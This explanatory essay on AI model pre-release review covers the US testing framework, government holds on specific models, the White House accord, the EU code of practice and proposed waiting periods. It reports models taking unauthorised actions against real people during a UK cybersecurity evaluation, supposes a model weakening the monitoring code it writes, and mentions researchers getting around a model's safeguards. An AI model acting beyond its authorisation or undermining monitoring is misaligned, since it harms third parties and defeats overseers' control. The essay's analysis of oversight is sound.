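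Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints. This avoids testing a version nobody will use, but reviewers find faults late. If a company retrains a model on day 25 to fix a fault, no published rule covers whether the new version gets another 30 days.

Another reported condition is that companies must keep submitted models in high-security environments and limit their own employees' access during the review. That would reduce the risk from internal use for a few weeks, but also give companies a reason to submit as late as they can.

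Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, which is odd because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. Nolan reported that some smaller companies worry about being left out, because customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say whether they took part. It remained unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The clearest known use of the framework is the review of GPT-6 Astra. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted the model and called the process "productive", but his statement does not reveal how long the review lasted or what it found.

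### Holds with no time limit

In June, before the framework existed, the government went further and asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traced the request to conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

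OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department's AI testing centre then ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, after what Geo News' *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) called technical testing and meetings.

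This was a staged release in which the model had to meet a condition before moving to the next stage. It took 13 days, less than half of what the order allows. Nobody has published the condition, and the model may have passed easily or the tests may not have been thorough. OpenAI complied with the request but said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

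In July the UK's AI Security Institute also ran cybersecurity evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Nolan reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and that GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary users would not have seen quite the same behaviour. Still, a benchmark that only measures hacking skill would not reveal whether a model picks targets nobody gave it.

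Anthropic had less warning than OpenAI. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things. Fable returned on 1 July.

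The order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing ten days before the shutdown. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the shutdown made the framework voluntary in name only. The blogger thezvi makes a similar argument in *The Once And Future Fable #4* and cites a New York Times report that the administration was pressing Meta to accept reviews after five other companies had agreed.

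The shutdown does not prove that the government would punish a company for refusing a review. It concerned a specific weakness and a model already on sale, and an official said the government used export controls as a last resort, after hours of asking for cooperation. But OpenAI received its own request less than two weeks later, when refusing would have seemed risky.

The Atlantic Council piece proposes that emergency orders against a model expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. The government would also have to send congressional committees a written finding of harm within 48 hours. The 30-day limit would be a maximum too, but it would limit how long officials can hold back a model without justifying themselves, rather than how long they can examine one.

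### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported as a voluntary agreement. It has four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they break into systems in unintended ways.
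2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the AI accord he signed with industry leaders "morally binding". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's text at length. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and doesn't name the auditors. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* noted that the accord originally had no deadlines either.

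The companies agreed to dates at a White House meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then. These dates are targets rather than deadlines because there is no stated penalty for missing them.

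Four weeks, including Christmas, is a short time for a company to choose an auditor. Anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired one by New Year, but not whether it chose well. None of these dates guarantees the auditor a set amount of time with a model before launch.

Federal guidance from October puts more weight on conditions than on time limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises voluntary practices from the NSA and two other agencies. Under these practices, companies should start or resume a training run only when their leadership is satisfied with the assessment. This sets no deadline, but it leaves the decision to people who may want the run finished.

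### The Pentagon and the EU

The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models encourages fast deployment. It requires vendors to make deployment possible, but doesn't order every unit to switch to a new model within a month. The target sets no minimum testing period, and the department's Barrier Removal Board can waive some of the tests.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June adds the condition that adopted systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", while also making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. Showing that a model has those qualities would require tests, and the time they take would make the 30-day target harder to meet.

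The review before release could save the military some work, since the NSA is part of the same department. But the NSA wants to know whether a model is dangerously good at hacking, while an officer who relies on the model needs to know how often it makes mistakes.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter generally calls for companies whose models pose the most serious risks to use independent outside evaluators. Exceptions include models that closely resemble one already shown to be safe. Under the code, evaluators should get enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, for example at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

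The EU code treats 28 days as roughly the minimum for a serious evaluation, while the US order treats 30 days as the most a government should ask for. Some o3 testers had only days, well short of the EU minimum. The code does not prevent a company from releasing a model against its evaluators' advice, but the EU can use its powers under the AI Act if it thinks the company has broken the law.

### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

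In his November essay on pacing AI development, Dario Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait of this kind. The proposed wait is part of a plan for legislation that also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

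The wait applies earlier than the other rules. A company could comply with the 30-day review and still have spent months using the model to design its successor. If the model had a fault, such as a tendency to weaken the monitoring code it writes, the fault could affect the next model before anyone noticed.

A 90-day wait for a new model would delay its successor by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the older model. If the new model would make them 1.5 times as fast, they would get as much done in 90 days with the old model as in 60 days with the new one, so the wait would delay the successor by 30 days. If it would make them three times as fast, the delay would be 60 days. The rule would therefore cause the longest delays when models contribute most to building their successors, which is also when a fault could spread furthest.

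David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. AI Central had made a similar charge against the White House accord. It argued that the signatories already have the safety teams and audits the accord describes, so if Congress turned it into law, smaller competitors would bear most of the new costs.

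That concern is reasonable for audits and resident evaluators, which take up a larger share of a small company's budget. It applies less to the wait, which requires few extra staff and most hurts a company with a much stronger model ready to use. At the moment, that means Anthropic and a few rivals. A leader could still gain from a rule that slowed its closest competitor at a critical time. But a wait that bound only American companies would help Chinese developers catch up, which an incumbent would not want.

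### A fixed wait or a gate that opens on evidence

A fixed waiting period doesn't require anyone to agree on what "safe" means. If the law requires 60 days between two public events, anyone can check whether a company complied. Dropping a week of testing also doesn't bring the release forward under a minimum wait, so companies have less reason to skip tests and testers have less reason to hurry.

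Dates are harder to check for events inside a company, such as the day staff first use a model to write code for the next one. The evaluators in Amodei's plan could look at the company's logs, but checking compliance would then depend on their access to those logs.

The phrase "much stronger" also raises the problem of measurement again. Suppose the law applied whenever a model's time horizon was at least twice its predecessor's. A company could train two models, each with 1.4 times the horizon of the last, and nearly double the horizon without having to wait. METR's estimates for individual models are uncertain enough to leave plenty of room for dispute about whether a model met the threshold.

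Staff could spend all 90 days of a waiting period on marketing. A gate at least requires someone to produce evidence before release. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

A gate is only as good as its tests. Imagine that 20% of new models have a serious fault. A gate whose tests catch 60% of those faults would let through faulty models 8% of the time. If the tests catch only 20%, it would be 16%. Now take a fixed wait with no required tests, and suppose that half of the companies use the time for testing that catches 60% of faults and the rest do nothing. Faulty models would get through 14% of the time. So a wait can do better than a weak gate, though not better than a good one. (This assumes that companies fix or withdraw any model whose fault they find.)

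The American gate may be closer to the weak kind. The government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had also stopped publishing its research, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. A weak gate can do harm if people take a pass as proof of safety, whereas nobody would take a 60-day delay before release as proof.

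A law could require both a minimum wait, to give testers time, and a completed review before release, to make sure someone uses that time. It would still have to settle what happens if the wait ends with a strange result unexplained. If the company may then release the model, the reviewers need proof of danger to stop it, as Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger launch. If the company must wait until the reviewers are satisfied, a cautious or politically motivated official could block the release indefinitely. Extensions of 30 days, each requiring new evidence, would be a compromise, but the government would need enough testers to produce that evidence in a month, possibly for several companies at once.
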